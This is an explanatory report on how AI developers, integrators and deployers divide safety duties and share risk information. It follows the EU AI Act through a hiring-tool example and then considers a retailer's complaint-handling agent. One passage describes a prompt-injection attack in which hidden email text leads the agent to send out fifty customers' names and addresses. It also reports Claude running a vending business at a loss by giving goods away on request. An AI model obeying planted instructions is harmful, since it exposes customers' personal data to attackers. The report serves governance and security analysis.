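# How AI Developers, Deployers and Users Divide Safety Duties and Share Safety Knowledge and Tools

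## Who is in the AI value chain and what each party knows

An AI value chain is the sequence of parties between the training of an AI model and the person its output affects. Many AI products now start from a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. One company trains the model, others adapt it or put software around it, and others use that software in their own work. Each makes choices that can cause or prevent harm, and each sees only part of the risk. Governments, industry bodies and the companies themselves have been trying to work out which safety duties each party should have, which depends largely on what each party knows.

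*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risk, gives the example of a hospital that uses a vision model (a model that interprets images) to look for skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to process returned goods. If the model is less accurate on darker skin, the hospital's patients suffer. The retailer has little reason to care about that, but it loses money if fraudsters learn to fool the image check. Both companies decide how they use the model, but neither had any say in its training.

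### The parties

In the hospital example, the *model developer* is the company that trained the vision model; EU law calls it the model's "provider". A *modifier* ("downstream modifier" in EU texts) changes the model itself, for instance by training it further on photographs of moles. An *integrator* ("downstream provider" in EU texts) builds the model into a product, such as the program a dermatologist opens in the clinic, and decides what the product is for. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the product in its own work. The dermatologist is the *end user*. The patient is the *affected person*, who bears the consequences of the result but may never use the software.

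One company can hold several of these roles. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that a large technology firm may train a model, build products on it and use those products itself. Writers also use the role names differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts the model, and calls the hospital a "user". "Deployer" may therefore refer to a different company from one paper to the next.

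### What each party knows

Risk information is whatever a party knows about how a model can fail or be misused, including test results, known limits, safeguards, usage logs and incidents. The developer holds most of the technical part, such as what data went into training, how the model did in tests and which safeguards it has. If customers reach the model through an API, a connection to the developer's own servers, the developer can also watch some of the use. But it doesn't know the setting in which customers use the model. Even a company that builds a system directly for one client may not find out what the client did with it after the prototype, because follow-up work does not scale, according to research cited in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

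A modifier knows what data it added. This matters because further training often gives a model capabilities that the original lacked, as Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. When that happens, the developer's test results describe a somewhat different model from the one in the clinic. The integrator knows how the model behaves alongside the other parts of the product.

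The hospital knows its patients and staff, and eventually learns of actual failures. Reed and colleagues think the organisation that uses a system best understands what will happen if it fails, but may not know about limits that someone earlier in the chain identified. The dermatologist sees individual cases. Participants at an AI Singapore discussion worried that users are so far from the controls that they trust the output too much (Norhashim, *AI Governance Roundtable #1*). The patient usually knows little beyond the outcome.

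The people with the least information are also the most exposed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. On a five-point scale of vulnerability, the median score for users and for affected people was 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. On the matching scale of responsibility, affected people scored 2 or 3 on most risks.

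### Down, up and sideways

Developers usually pass their findings down the chain to integrators and deployers in a model card, a standard document that sets out a model's training data, intended uses, test results (including results for subgroups) and known failures. In Teichmann's account, the integrator uses the card for its own risk assessment and then writes documentation for the deployer. If the developer left out the results by skin tone, the hospital's instructions will probably lack them too.

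Information moves up the value chain when a deployer reports what went wrong. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), calls for information about intended uses to flow down the chain and information about refinements and actual impacts to flow up, so that developers can adjust their systems. Brown relays a proposal from Stanford researchers that users should report failures the way people report software bugs, and that developers should notify everyone who relies on a model when they change or withdraw it. If anyone can download the model, the developer may not know whom to notify.

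Competing developers can also share information with each other. Barrett and colleagues mention information sharing and analysis organisations, where companies exchange warnings about threats, as one place to report serious vulnerabilities and incidents. An early joint effort in 2022 was more an agreement on conduct than an exchange of findings. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs adopted common practices for releasing language models, including documenting known vulnerabilities.

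How widely this information is shared depends partly on how sensitive it is. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe with support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, matches the channel to the sensitivity of the information. General facts about a model can go on a public website. Two companies can share performance figures and test procedures under a confidentiality agreement. Security weaknesses and data sources might go only to a regulator, or to a trusted third party that checks them. With a third-party check, the hospital learns that someone competent has reviewed the information but doesn't see it.

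Schnurr also notes that the companies at the two ends of a chain may not know of each other, a problem that no confidentiality agreement solves. A developer that sells to one company, which sells to another, may not know that its model is now part of a medical product. The maker of that product may not be able to name all its suppliers' suppliers.

### Principles for dividing the duties

The earlier proposals mostly listed what a regulator should weigh. Brown, writing for British policymakers in June 2023, offered four principles: transparency (what information each party can supply), incentivisation (who has most reason to act, or could be given one), efficacy (who can act most effectively) and accountability, chiefly through contracts. Brown acknowledged that a small firm has little power to negotiate contract terms with a large developer. Nine months later, NTIA found good reasons to hold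 both developers and deployers accountable, but left the division of responsibility between them to be worked out "elsewhere".

Teichmann's four principles are easier to apply to a particular task:

- *Control*: the duty falls on whoever can change or stop the thing that does the harm. The developer controls the training data, and the hospital controls whether a doctor reviews each result.
- *Foreseeability*: it falls on whoever could reasonably have seen the harm coming. A hospital can foresee that doctors will lean on the tool too heavily.
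- *Benefit*: it falls on whoever gains, by the reasoning that makes a polluter pay.
- *Capability*: it falls on whoever has the skill, resources and access to do the job.

Teichmann argues that the principles work together, so that no party can avoid responsibility by blaming another. That seems right for many tasks, but the principles can also assign the same task to different parties. Suppose the vision model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and a small company has built the clinic's program on its own copy. If someone then discovers the weakness on darker skin, the small company is responsible under the principle of control, because the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. Under the principle of capability, the developer is responsible, because it has the computing power and the researchers to retrain the model.

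Teichmann suggests that a small firm in roughly this position has a modest duty to document the limits, test the narrow use, and leave major repairs to the original developer. This is sensible, but it does little for the patient until the developer acts and the small firm installs the fix. For grey areas, Teichmann suggests asking who has both control over the problem and the capability to address it. No single firm has both here.

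In the Berkeley profile, Barrett and colleagues instead propose that an organisation is responsible for a risk-management task if it has enough information, capability or opportunity to develop capability for constructive action, or if it has substantially more of these than others in the chain. A company that had the chance to develop the capability but didn't is therefore still responsible. Because the first condition sets a threshold rather than picking a single best-placed party, two companies can be responsible for the same task.

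The profile is voluntary. Its tasks for developers include running tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, looking for foreseeable misuse and taking precautions against it, and sharing what they know about risk factors and incidents, including near misses. Integrators and deployers establish the context of use, ask for more information when they need it, and report serious faults up the value chain. A company that substantially extends a model should also consider the developers' tasks, so both companies in the open-weight example would have work to do. Overlapping duties are safer than a gap, though they can mean duplicating work.

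### The case for each end of the chain

The argument for placing duties upstream, with the developer, rests on expertise and reach. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave general-purpose developers a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, about level with governments, regulators and standards bodies. The same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so fixing it can reduce several risks at once for every customer. European civil society groups, quoted by Brown, observed that several hundred applications may rest on one general-purpose system and inherit its faults. They argued that moving the obligations entirely downstream would make systems less safe, because the smaller companies there lack the skills and access to change anything.

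In the survey, Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. A high score therefore partly reflects a party's skill, not just whether it ought to act.

Brown also cites a 1916 case in which the New York Court of Appeals held that Buick could not put a car on the market without ordinary, simple tests of its component parts, because neither the buyer nor the dealer had any real insight into how the car was made. Commentators have read the case as support for placing duties on the company best placed to know. But Buick assembled the car, so its nearest counterpart is the integrator, which has no ordinary, simple test that would reveal everything wrong with a general-purpose model. Participants at the AI Singapore roundtable also discussed whether the developer is more like a supplier of raw material or a maker of components. According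 to Norhashim, the developer's liability grows with the number of design choices it makes and shrinks where others can inspect those choices.

The argument for placing safety duties downstream is that harm depends on context. The weakness on darker skin is dangerous in a clinic but may not matter at a returns desk, and the developer cannot tell from the model whether it will cause harm. The hospital can validate the tool on its own patients, train its doctors and stop using the tool, which no developer can do for every customer. NTIA adds that some risks cannot be identified before deployment. In response to NTIA's consultation, the Center for Data Innovation urged regulators to focus on the organisations that deploy algorithms, arguing that they make the decisions that matter most to society.

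To a fair extent, the two arguments concern different harms. The risk of a misdiagnosis depends on the clinic where the model is used, while the risk that a model helps someone with a weapon depends much less on which product it is part of. For the most severe risks of this second kind, Saeri and colleagues think action by deployers or end users would come too late or be too small in scale. The EU's AI Act accordingly attaches some duties to models and others to uses.

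### Why a duty fails without information

Regulation normally assumes that the party with a duty knows the risk and can control it. Reed and colleagues, whose research receives financial support from Microsoft, describe three reasons why that party may not know the risk in an AI value chain. Another company may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. The company that created the risk may not have noticed it, or the risk may not have existed until the parts were used together.

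Suppose the hospital has a duty to prevent unequal diagnosis, but the developer never shared its results by skin tone. The hospital can train its staff and complete its paperwork and still not know which patients the system is more likely to misdiagnose. It could run its own tests, but only if it suspected the problem and had enough images. Punishing it would do little to produce the missing knowledge. A court may well excuse the hospital, because legal responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on what was foreseeable, but that would not help the patient either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, which can undermine it when those users have no practical control.

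Regulators often supervise deployers directly, and Norhashim reports a concern that, without clear guidance on their duties, deployers may press developers for more information than they need.

Companies may not recognise the risks nearest to them. In the disclosure study, Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 large companies and estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest acknowledged no AI risk. Companies in the roles that experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among general-purpose developers, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. However, a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, and the sample excluded several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. A small integrator without a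 negotiated contract may still have only the public documents to rely on. Interviews with 27 AI practitioners, which Brown cites, suggest another obstacle, because the practitioners readily acknowledged harms but thought that dealing with them was somebody else's job.

Three questions apply to any law, industry framework or incident in this field. Who must act, and does that party have the knowledge and control to do it? What do the parties share to save money, since a test or safeguard from one company may spare others from paying for their own? Who decides what the others learn: the developer alone, the parties to a contract, or a regulator?

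## The EU AI Act, followed through a hiring tool

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places legal duties on companies at each stage of the value chain. One set of rules applies to companies that develop general-purpose models. Another applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, and is stricter for riskier uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, lists CV-sorting software for hiring as "high-risk", along with exam scoring and credit scoring. Most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on its "provider", the company that puts it on the market. The Act also calls the developer of a general-purpose model its provider, so a hiring tool built on such a model can have two providers with different duties.

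Suppose a software firm builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks candidates. The firm pays a developer for access to the general-purpose language model that the tool runs on. An employer buys the tool, and a recruiter uses it to cut 400 applications to a shortlist of ten. One of the other 390 applicants wants to know why they were not shortlisted.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through nearly the same case with software developers and compliance staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In their version, the tool extracts the facts from each CV and job description, then turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It scores each candidate by how well the two vectors match, or uses the language model's rating instead, and ranks the candidates by score. A person makes the final decision. A language model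 can do several of these steps at once, which saves effort but makes it harder to tell where a score came from.

### What the developer hands over

The developer has duties whether or not anyone uses its model for hiring. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires it, in paragraph 1(b), to write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into a product, and to keep that documentation up to date. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. The European Commission's *Recital 101*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that this is needed because many products may be built on one model, and their makers must understand the model to integrate it and comply with the law.

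The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that suit it, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, input and output formats, and the technical means of integration. It also includes the type, origin and curation methods of the data. It does not mention error rates, bias or any test results. Those results belong in a fuller file under Article 53(1)(a), which the developer shows to the AI Office and national authorities on request.

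If a software firm cannot comply without knowing how the model handles CVs in Polish, it might argue that documentation lacking this information fails the first test, even if the documentation contains every item in Annex XII. But the whole duty is subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets, so the developer might answer that its test results are confidential. Article 53 has no rule for settling such a dispute.

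*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply. Developers that do not sign it must demonstrate compliance in some other adequate way. The code's Model Documentation Form turns the developer's lists into entries, each with boxes for the AI Office, national authorities and integrators, and a cross marks who should receive the entry. Developers send integrators their entries without waiting for a request, but the AI Office and national authorities must ask for theirs and state their legal basis and purpose.

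| Entry in the form | Software firm | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | On request |
| Hardware and software the model needs | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | A range | Exact figure for the AI Office, a range for national authorities |
| Types and sources of data, and how the developer processed them | Yes | On request |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | No | On request |
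| Steps taken against bias in the data | No | On request |
| Design of the training process, and the reasons for it | No | On request |

The software firm therefore learns that the developer crawled the web for data and roughly how it cleaned it, but not which languages or countries it covers or what the developer did about bias. A national authority checking the hiring tool can get these answers through the AI Office, though the firm may never have seen them. The form has no entry for test results. Developers of the most capable models describe their safety tests to the AI Office in a separate Model Report.

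Developers that sign the Code also promise to give integrators any further information they need to understand the model's relevant limits or to comply with the Act. They must supply it within 14 days of a request, barring exceptional circumstances and again subject to trade secrets. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code leaves the integrator's information gaps largely open, but they do not address this promise when they discuss the Code. The promise weakens their conclusion somewhat, because the software firm could use it to ask for the results on Polish CVs that Annex XII leaves out. How much it helps will depend on how readily developers invoke trade secrets.

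A different exception applies if the firm chooses an open model. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information do not have to write the documentation for integrators or authorities, unless the model poses systemic risk. The firm could examine such a model directly but could not insist on the documentation.

### What the software firm has to prove

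The firm's own duties are much heavier. Articles 9 to 15 require it to run a continuous risk-management process, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also give employers usable instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm demonstrates this in a conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the legal requirements. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents.

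Punzi and colleagues broke Articles 9 to 15, together with the annex on technical documentation, into 94 requirements and 488 questions for development teams. The firm can answer many of the questions from its own records, such as which languages the tool supports, how it chose its test CVs and who labelled them. Others concern the model, such as whether the firm can see the whole computation, including the steps that a supplier's components perform, and which features of a candidate it assumes will predict job performance. A firm that sends a CV to someone else's model and gets back a score can answer these only in part.

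Schnurr goes through the same duties and lists what a supplier could contribute to each:

- For data governance, the firm might need to know what is in the datasets, where the developer found gaps, and what its bias assessments showed.
- For accuracy, it would help to know how the model's performance varies between settings and over time, and what tends to make it worse. The firm's technical documentation has to state how accurate the tool is for the particular groups of people on whom employers will use it.
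- For record-keeping, some of the logs may exist only on the developer's servers. A company that reaches a model through an API typically cannot see them.
- For monitoring after the sale, the firm needs to hear about updates and newly discovered weaknesses. If the developer changes the model in March, the tool may not rank candidates as it did in February.

Annex XII supplies some of the first item and almost nothing of the rest.

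Still, the firm can find out a good deal by itself. Punzi and colleagues suggest running simulated applicants with varied profiles through the tool, and deleting parts of a CV to see how the score changes. If two otherwise identical CVs get different scores because one has a foreign-sounding name, the firm has found the problem in the product that employers will use. Schnurr also accepts that a firm can in principle test the finished system independently. The firm will find it harder to learn what causes a problem, or whether the next version of the model will have it too. It may also miss a weakness it never thought to test for, even if the developer or another customer already knows about it.

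For integrators, test results, known failures and notice of changes look more useful than most of the entries that the Code's form reserves for the authorities. Punzi and colleagues argue that access to the authorities' fuller file would enable integrators to comply. Some of the file would probably help, but the form recommends only 200 words on measures against bias, and a description of that length won't tell a firm how the model treats nurses who trained abroad.

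The study is a legal analysis of a simplified case. Six of its fifteen authors work at the bank, which would be in the integrator's position. The study does not record any attempt to get information from a developer, so it cannot show how often developers refuse. It also leaves testing the toolkit with users to later work. It does show that a firm must prove many more things than a developer must tell it.

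### The contract in between

The Act leaves the firm and its suppliers to close that gap by contract. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies a component or service for it, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) amended the paragraph. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, lists AI models among the supplies, so a developer can hardly argue that the paragraph doesn't cover its model. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open.

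On Schnurr's reading, a supplier within the scope of the paragraph cannot contract out of the duty, though the two sides can decide how to fulfil it. The firm is entitled only to information it needs for a specific duty under the Act, and only as far as the generally acknowledged state of the art allows. It could ask how accuracy varies by language, since it has to document that, but it could not demand the training code without such a need. Schnurr would also let the firm ask for more information about components that have a greater effect on the system's risks. That would favour the software firm here, because the language model does most of the ranking.

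A useful contract would require the developer to tell the firm about updates and newly discovered faults without being asked, since the firm cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. It would also give the firm the right to ask its own questions, for instance when an employer reports odd rankings. Schnurr adds that the contract should specify what happens if the developer cannot or will not provide something. This matters most after a serious incident, because the Act does not separately require suppliers to help with the firm's investigation.

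Trade secrets also limit the contract. Recital 88 of the Act says that suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets when they share information, although Article 25(5) expressly protects trade secrets only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, and the written agreements are in paragraph 4. Schnurr counts source code, internal documentation and model weights among the things that may need protection. Developers may be reluctant to share performance figures for competitive reasons, and details of security weaknesses could help an attacker. These concerns are reasonable, but the software firm cannot easily judge whether a particular refusal protects a real secret or merely saves the developer some work.

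A check by a trusted third party could avoid this problem. Article 25(4) does not provide for one, but Schnurr thinks the parties could write it into their contract. Sending the information to a regulator instead would be a bigger step, because the Act requires the developer to give it to the firm. This would need official guidance on when reporting to the regulator fulfils the developer's duty.

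#### Why the firm in the middle bargains weakly

The firm needs the contract more than the developer does. If the developer refuses, the firm is still legally responsible for the conformity assessment and may have no product to sell. The developer would lose only one customer among many if the firm refused. Punzi and colleagues point out that developers also hold most of the technical knowledge, computing resources and means of evaluating models, so the firm may not know which questions to ask.

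A developer that finds the duties too uncertain or too expensive can also stay out of the high-risk market. Schnurr warns that this could deprive areas such as medicine of useful tools. Article 25(4) contains no explicit opt-out for suppliers, but Schnurr recommends letting them rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they have marketed the model for such uses or knowingly accepted them. This would be a fair way for the developer to avoid risks it never agreed to take on. It would also strengthen the developer's bargaining position, because the developer could credibly refuse to let the model be used for hiring unless its terms were accepted.

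Competition, however, gives developers a reason to help software firms comply, because those firms may prefer developers that do. Some developers may also see good documentation as a selling point. Schnurr expects these incentives to produce agreements, but concedes that differences in power and information will prevent some. Much depends on whether the firm could switch to another model without rebuilding and retesting its tool.

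The firm may have no contract with the developer, because many companies get their models through a cloud service that hosts models from several developers. Article 25(4) seems to require a direct agreement between the software firm and each supplier, but Schnurr prefers that information pass along the existing contracts, from the developer to the cloud company to the firm. The duty would then bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the firm concerning the hiring tool. This is more practical than tracking down every supplier's supplier, but the firm would have no direct claim on the developer, and what it learned would depend on a contract between two larger companies. Schnurr recognises that the Act largely does not address contracts between suppliers and asks for guidance on them. Microsoft, one of the paper's supporters, runs such a cloud service.

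#### Guidelines and model terms

The Commission has been slow to help. Under Article 25, the AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these contracts, but Punzi and colleagues (2026) report that it had not yet done so. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June the AI Office was still working on guidelines about responsibilities along the value chain and what counts as a substantial modification. The Commission had published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May, more than three months late, but *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that they covered only which systems are high-risk and left the duties for later.

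In the meantime, companies can borrow clauses written for other purposes. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document and not an official position, is for public bodies that buy AI systems. The law firm Cooley, in *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, says private organisations can use the clauses too. They seem to suit the employer's purchase of the tool better than the software firm's purchase of the model. The SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), from a British society for technology lawyers, include a sample clause on a provider's third-party suppliers. Sample clauses save drafting time and give a small firm a text to cite in negotiations, but a developer with standard terms can still decline them.

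### When the employer becomes the provider

Once the software firm sells the tool, the employer is normally a deployer, with lighter duties than the firm. But an employer can become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. Article 25(1) gives three ways in which this happens, and they apply equally to distributors, importers and other third parties:

- *The company puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system.* A recruitment agency that sells the tool under its own brand becomes the provider, though it can agree with the software firm to divide the obligations differently.
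- *It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk.* A large employer might rework how the tool scores candidates.
- *It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.* An employer that takes a general office chatbot and has it rank applicants is the obvious case.

A fourth rule covers safety components in products such as machinery, and can make the product's manufacturer the provider. It does not affect hiring tools.

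The third way is probably the easiest to do by accident. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten may make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with the full list of duties from risk management to conformity assessment. Both the recruiter and the employer may be unaware of this.

In all three cases, the original company stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate closely with the new provider. It must supply the necessary information and the technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific, so that it now includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

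Parliament and the Council did not add the same list to Article 25(4). As a result, an employer that turns a chatbot into a hiring tool has an explicit right to information about the chatbot's known failures, while a software firm that buys a model to build a hiring tool has to argue that the same information is "necessary". However, the employer loses this right if the original company has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then have all the duties of a provider without any right to help in meeting them.

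According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that trains the underlying model further can become the developer of a new model under the law, for instance if it uses a third of the computing power used to train the original.

### The recruiter and the applicant

An employer that uses the tool as sold has the duties of a deployer under Article 26. In Teichmann's account, it must follow the provider's instructions, arrange proper human oversight, train its staff and monitor how the tool performs. It must also make sure its input data are relevant and keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. If the tool is found to be unlawful or dangerous, the employer must stop using it. The employer must be open with the people affected and, in certain cases, assess the effect on their fundamental rights before using the tool.

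These duties fit what an employer can control. An employer can make its recruiters read the CVs at the bottom of the list, which the software firm cannot do. But good oversight also depends on what the employer's suppliers provide. Punzi and colleagues write that recruiters should understand why a candidate received a certain score, so that they can spot mistakes and overrule the tool. A recruiter who sees only "61 out of 100" has to read the CV from scratch to overrule it, which is the work employers buy such tools to avoid.

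The rejected applicant has a right to an explanation under Article 86. According to Punzi and colleagues, the employer tells applicants what role the AI system played in the decision and must be able to explain its main elements clearly and meaningfully to anyone who asks. A useful answer might be that the tool ranked the applicant 43rd, that the recruiter looked only at the top 20, and that a missing certificate counted most against the application. The applicant could then correct the mistake by pointing out that the certificate was on the second page of the application.

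The employer may not be able to give that answer. It knows how far down the list the recruiter read, but only the software firm can say how the tool combines its scores. Even the firm may not know why the model rated one CV below another. The firm could ask the model to justify the score, but a fluent justification may not give the real reason. With an open model, the firm could use techniques that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the result. With a closed model, it has to infer this from the model's outputs, for example by removing the certificate from a CV and comparing the scores.

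The applicant's right applies only against the employer. The applicant has no claim to the developer's documentation for integrators, and the only document that Article 53 requires the developer to publish is a summary of the training content. That summary might show that the model was trained on web pages, but it will not explain why an applicant was not shortlisted.

### The postponement

Most of the high-risk rules for the hiring tool do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, and a European Commission page on AI agents still lists that date, but the Digital Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

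The developer's duties start on different dates. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The software firm can therefore already expect the Annex XII documentation for a newer model. Article 25 is part of the high-risk rules, so the duty to make a written agreement about the hiring tool appears not to apply until December 2027.

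The main argument for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one standard, on quality management. Without the others, the software firm would have had to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is for ranking job applicants, and perhaps redo the work if a standard later set a different level. The expense of doing the work twice may lead a small company to leave the market, though a large one can afford it.

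That is a good argument for some delay, but it supports this particular delay less clearly. The Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards and guidance, but CERRE notes that Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let a firm plan its budget, and they prevent slow standards bodies from postponing the law indefinitely. But if the remaining standards are late again, the firm will have the same problem in December 2027 that it would have had in August 2026.

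The delay also makes things harder for the software firm, which has to design, test and document the tool before the rules apply. It needs the developer's help during 2027 but cannot yet rely on Article 25(4) to get it. Schnurr reports that integrators are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk duties. A firm that prepared for the original date has also paid for work that its competitors could put off.

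The postponement mostly helps the developer, which can wait for the guidelines and model terms before settling its contracts. The employer gains time to train recruiters and set up oversight, but it is buying tools that have not had to go through the Act's conformity assessment, and it is still subject to employment and anti-discrimination law. If a tool is biased, the employer may have to answer for it with less evidence from the developer than it would have had under the Act.

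Applicants gain the least from the 16-month delay, because the problems the Commission cites to justify the Act continue during it. The Commission says that people can find it hard to tell whether AI has put them at an unfair disadvantage, for instance in a hiring decision, and that existing law is insufficient. One could argue that applicants are still better off with clear rules in 2027 than with confused ones in 2026, because a law that companies do not know how to follow produces paperwork instead of protection.

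The right to an explanation may have taken effect before the rules that support it. Article 86 is outside the high-risk chapter, and the Parliament's timeline gives no separate date for it, so it appears to fall under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. If so, a rejected applicant can already ask the employer for the reasons. But the Act does not yet require the software firm to make the tool's scores understandable to recruiters, or the employer to keep the logs.

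## An AI agent built from several companies' parts

The hiring tool ran on one model, and one firm built the product around it. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software, often has more suppliers. Suppose a furniture retailer wants an agent to handle complaints. One company supplies the language model, which the agent reaches over an API. A second supplies the agent platform, the software that hosts the agent, tracks its progress and connects it to other programs. A third supplies the tools the agent uses to read email, look up orders and pay refunds. The retailer writes the agent's instructions, connects the parts and runs the agent.

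The agent opens an email that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to reply with the names and addresses of the last fifty people who bought a sofa, and it sends them. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

Every supplier can argue that its own part worked. The model followed instructions, the platform delivered the email, and the order database answered a request that came with a valid password. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) that writes security guidance, describes how such arguments usually go: the model's developer blames the set-up, the cloud company blames its customer, and the people who built the application blame the model.

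### Risks that no single part contains

The model developer can test how easily hidden instructions fool its model, but it cannot test this agent because it doesn't know that the retailer has given it access to both an inbox that anyone can write to and a database of home addresses. Either connection would be fairly harmless without the other. An agent that reads strangers' email but cannot look up orders has no addresses to leak, and one that looks up orders only for staff will rarely meet a hostile instruction. The developer also couldn't test every arrangement in advance, because a platform with 20 optional tools allows more than a million combinations, even before counting differences in permissions and instructions.

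Agents can also contain other agents. Schnurr describes a financial adviser made of four specialised agents, for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk, each of which may run on a different model. The agents' interaction can produce behaviour that none of the models shows alone, so testing each model separately is not enough to test the adviser. Many agents also search the web as they work, and the results, which affect their behaviour, change from day to day.

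*Regulating AI Agents* recounts two experiments from 2025 that show how much an agent's setting matters. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office, where Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. With improved models and a second agent as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system later lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Newer models may be harder to persuade to give things away, but the system's results in Anthropic's offices were still a poor guide to how it would perform in a newsroom.

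The developer still has to test its model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them as parts of agents with tools, not just as chatbots. Some problems are also best fixed in the model. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which the developer can do more reliably than dozens of agent builders with overlapping filters. The same is probably true of making a model resist hidden instructions, since any improvement reaches every customer. Even so, the retailer has to test the combined agent, and retest it whenever it adds a tool.

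### The cloud model of shared responsibility

Cloud computing raised a simpler version of the problem. A company with its own data centre has to secure everything in it. When the company moves to the cloud, as Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* explains, some of the tasks pass to the provider, and how many depends on what the company rents. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* goes through the options:

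- *Infrastructure as a service*: the provider looks after the machines, and the customer looks after the operating system, network controls, applications and data.
- *Platform as a service*: the provider also manages the operating system, which leaves the customer with its applications and data.
- *Software as a service*: the provider runs the finished program, and the customer has the least to do.

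In cloud computing, whoever operates a component is responsible for securing it. The provider has to keep intruders out of the data centre, for example, while the customer has to update the operating system on a rented machine. Microsoft has extended this division of responsibility to AI with three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application, and the way people use it.

### The agent, layer by layer

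CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (May 2026) expands this to five layers and eight roles. The aim is to divide an AI system into components and give each exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result. Other parties may only support the work, or they may be "responsible" for it, which in ordinary management usage means they do it.

One company can have several roles. In the retailer's case, the model developer trains the model and serves it to customers. The platform company provides the agent software and the servers. The retailer is the application developer, because it connected the parts, and it also governs and uses the agent. The last of the eight roles is the data provider, which supplies data for training, testing or running a system. A search service might fit this role, but a company whose software pays refunds fits it poorly.

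| Layer | Who answers for it here | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Retailer | Purpose of the agent, acceptable risk, rules of the sector, staff training |
| Information | Retailer, with the model developer for content filtering | Which data the agent may see, and what it may remember |
| Application | Retailer, with the platform company for safe execution of tools | Connections, permissions, checks on incoming text, a way for staff to intervene |
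| Platform | Platform company, with the model developer for the model's safety systems | Servers, separation between customers, settings for logs |
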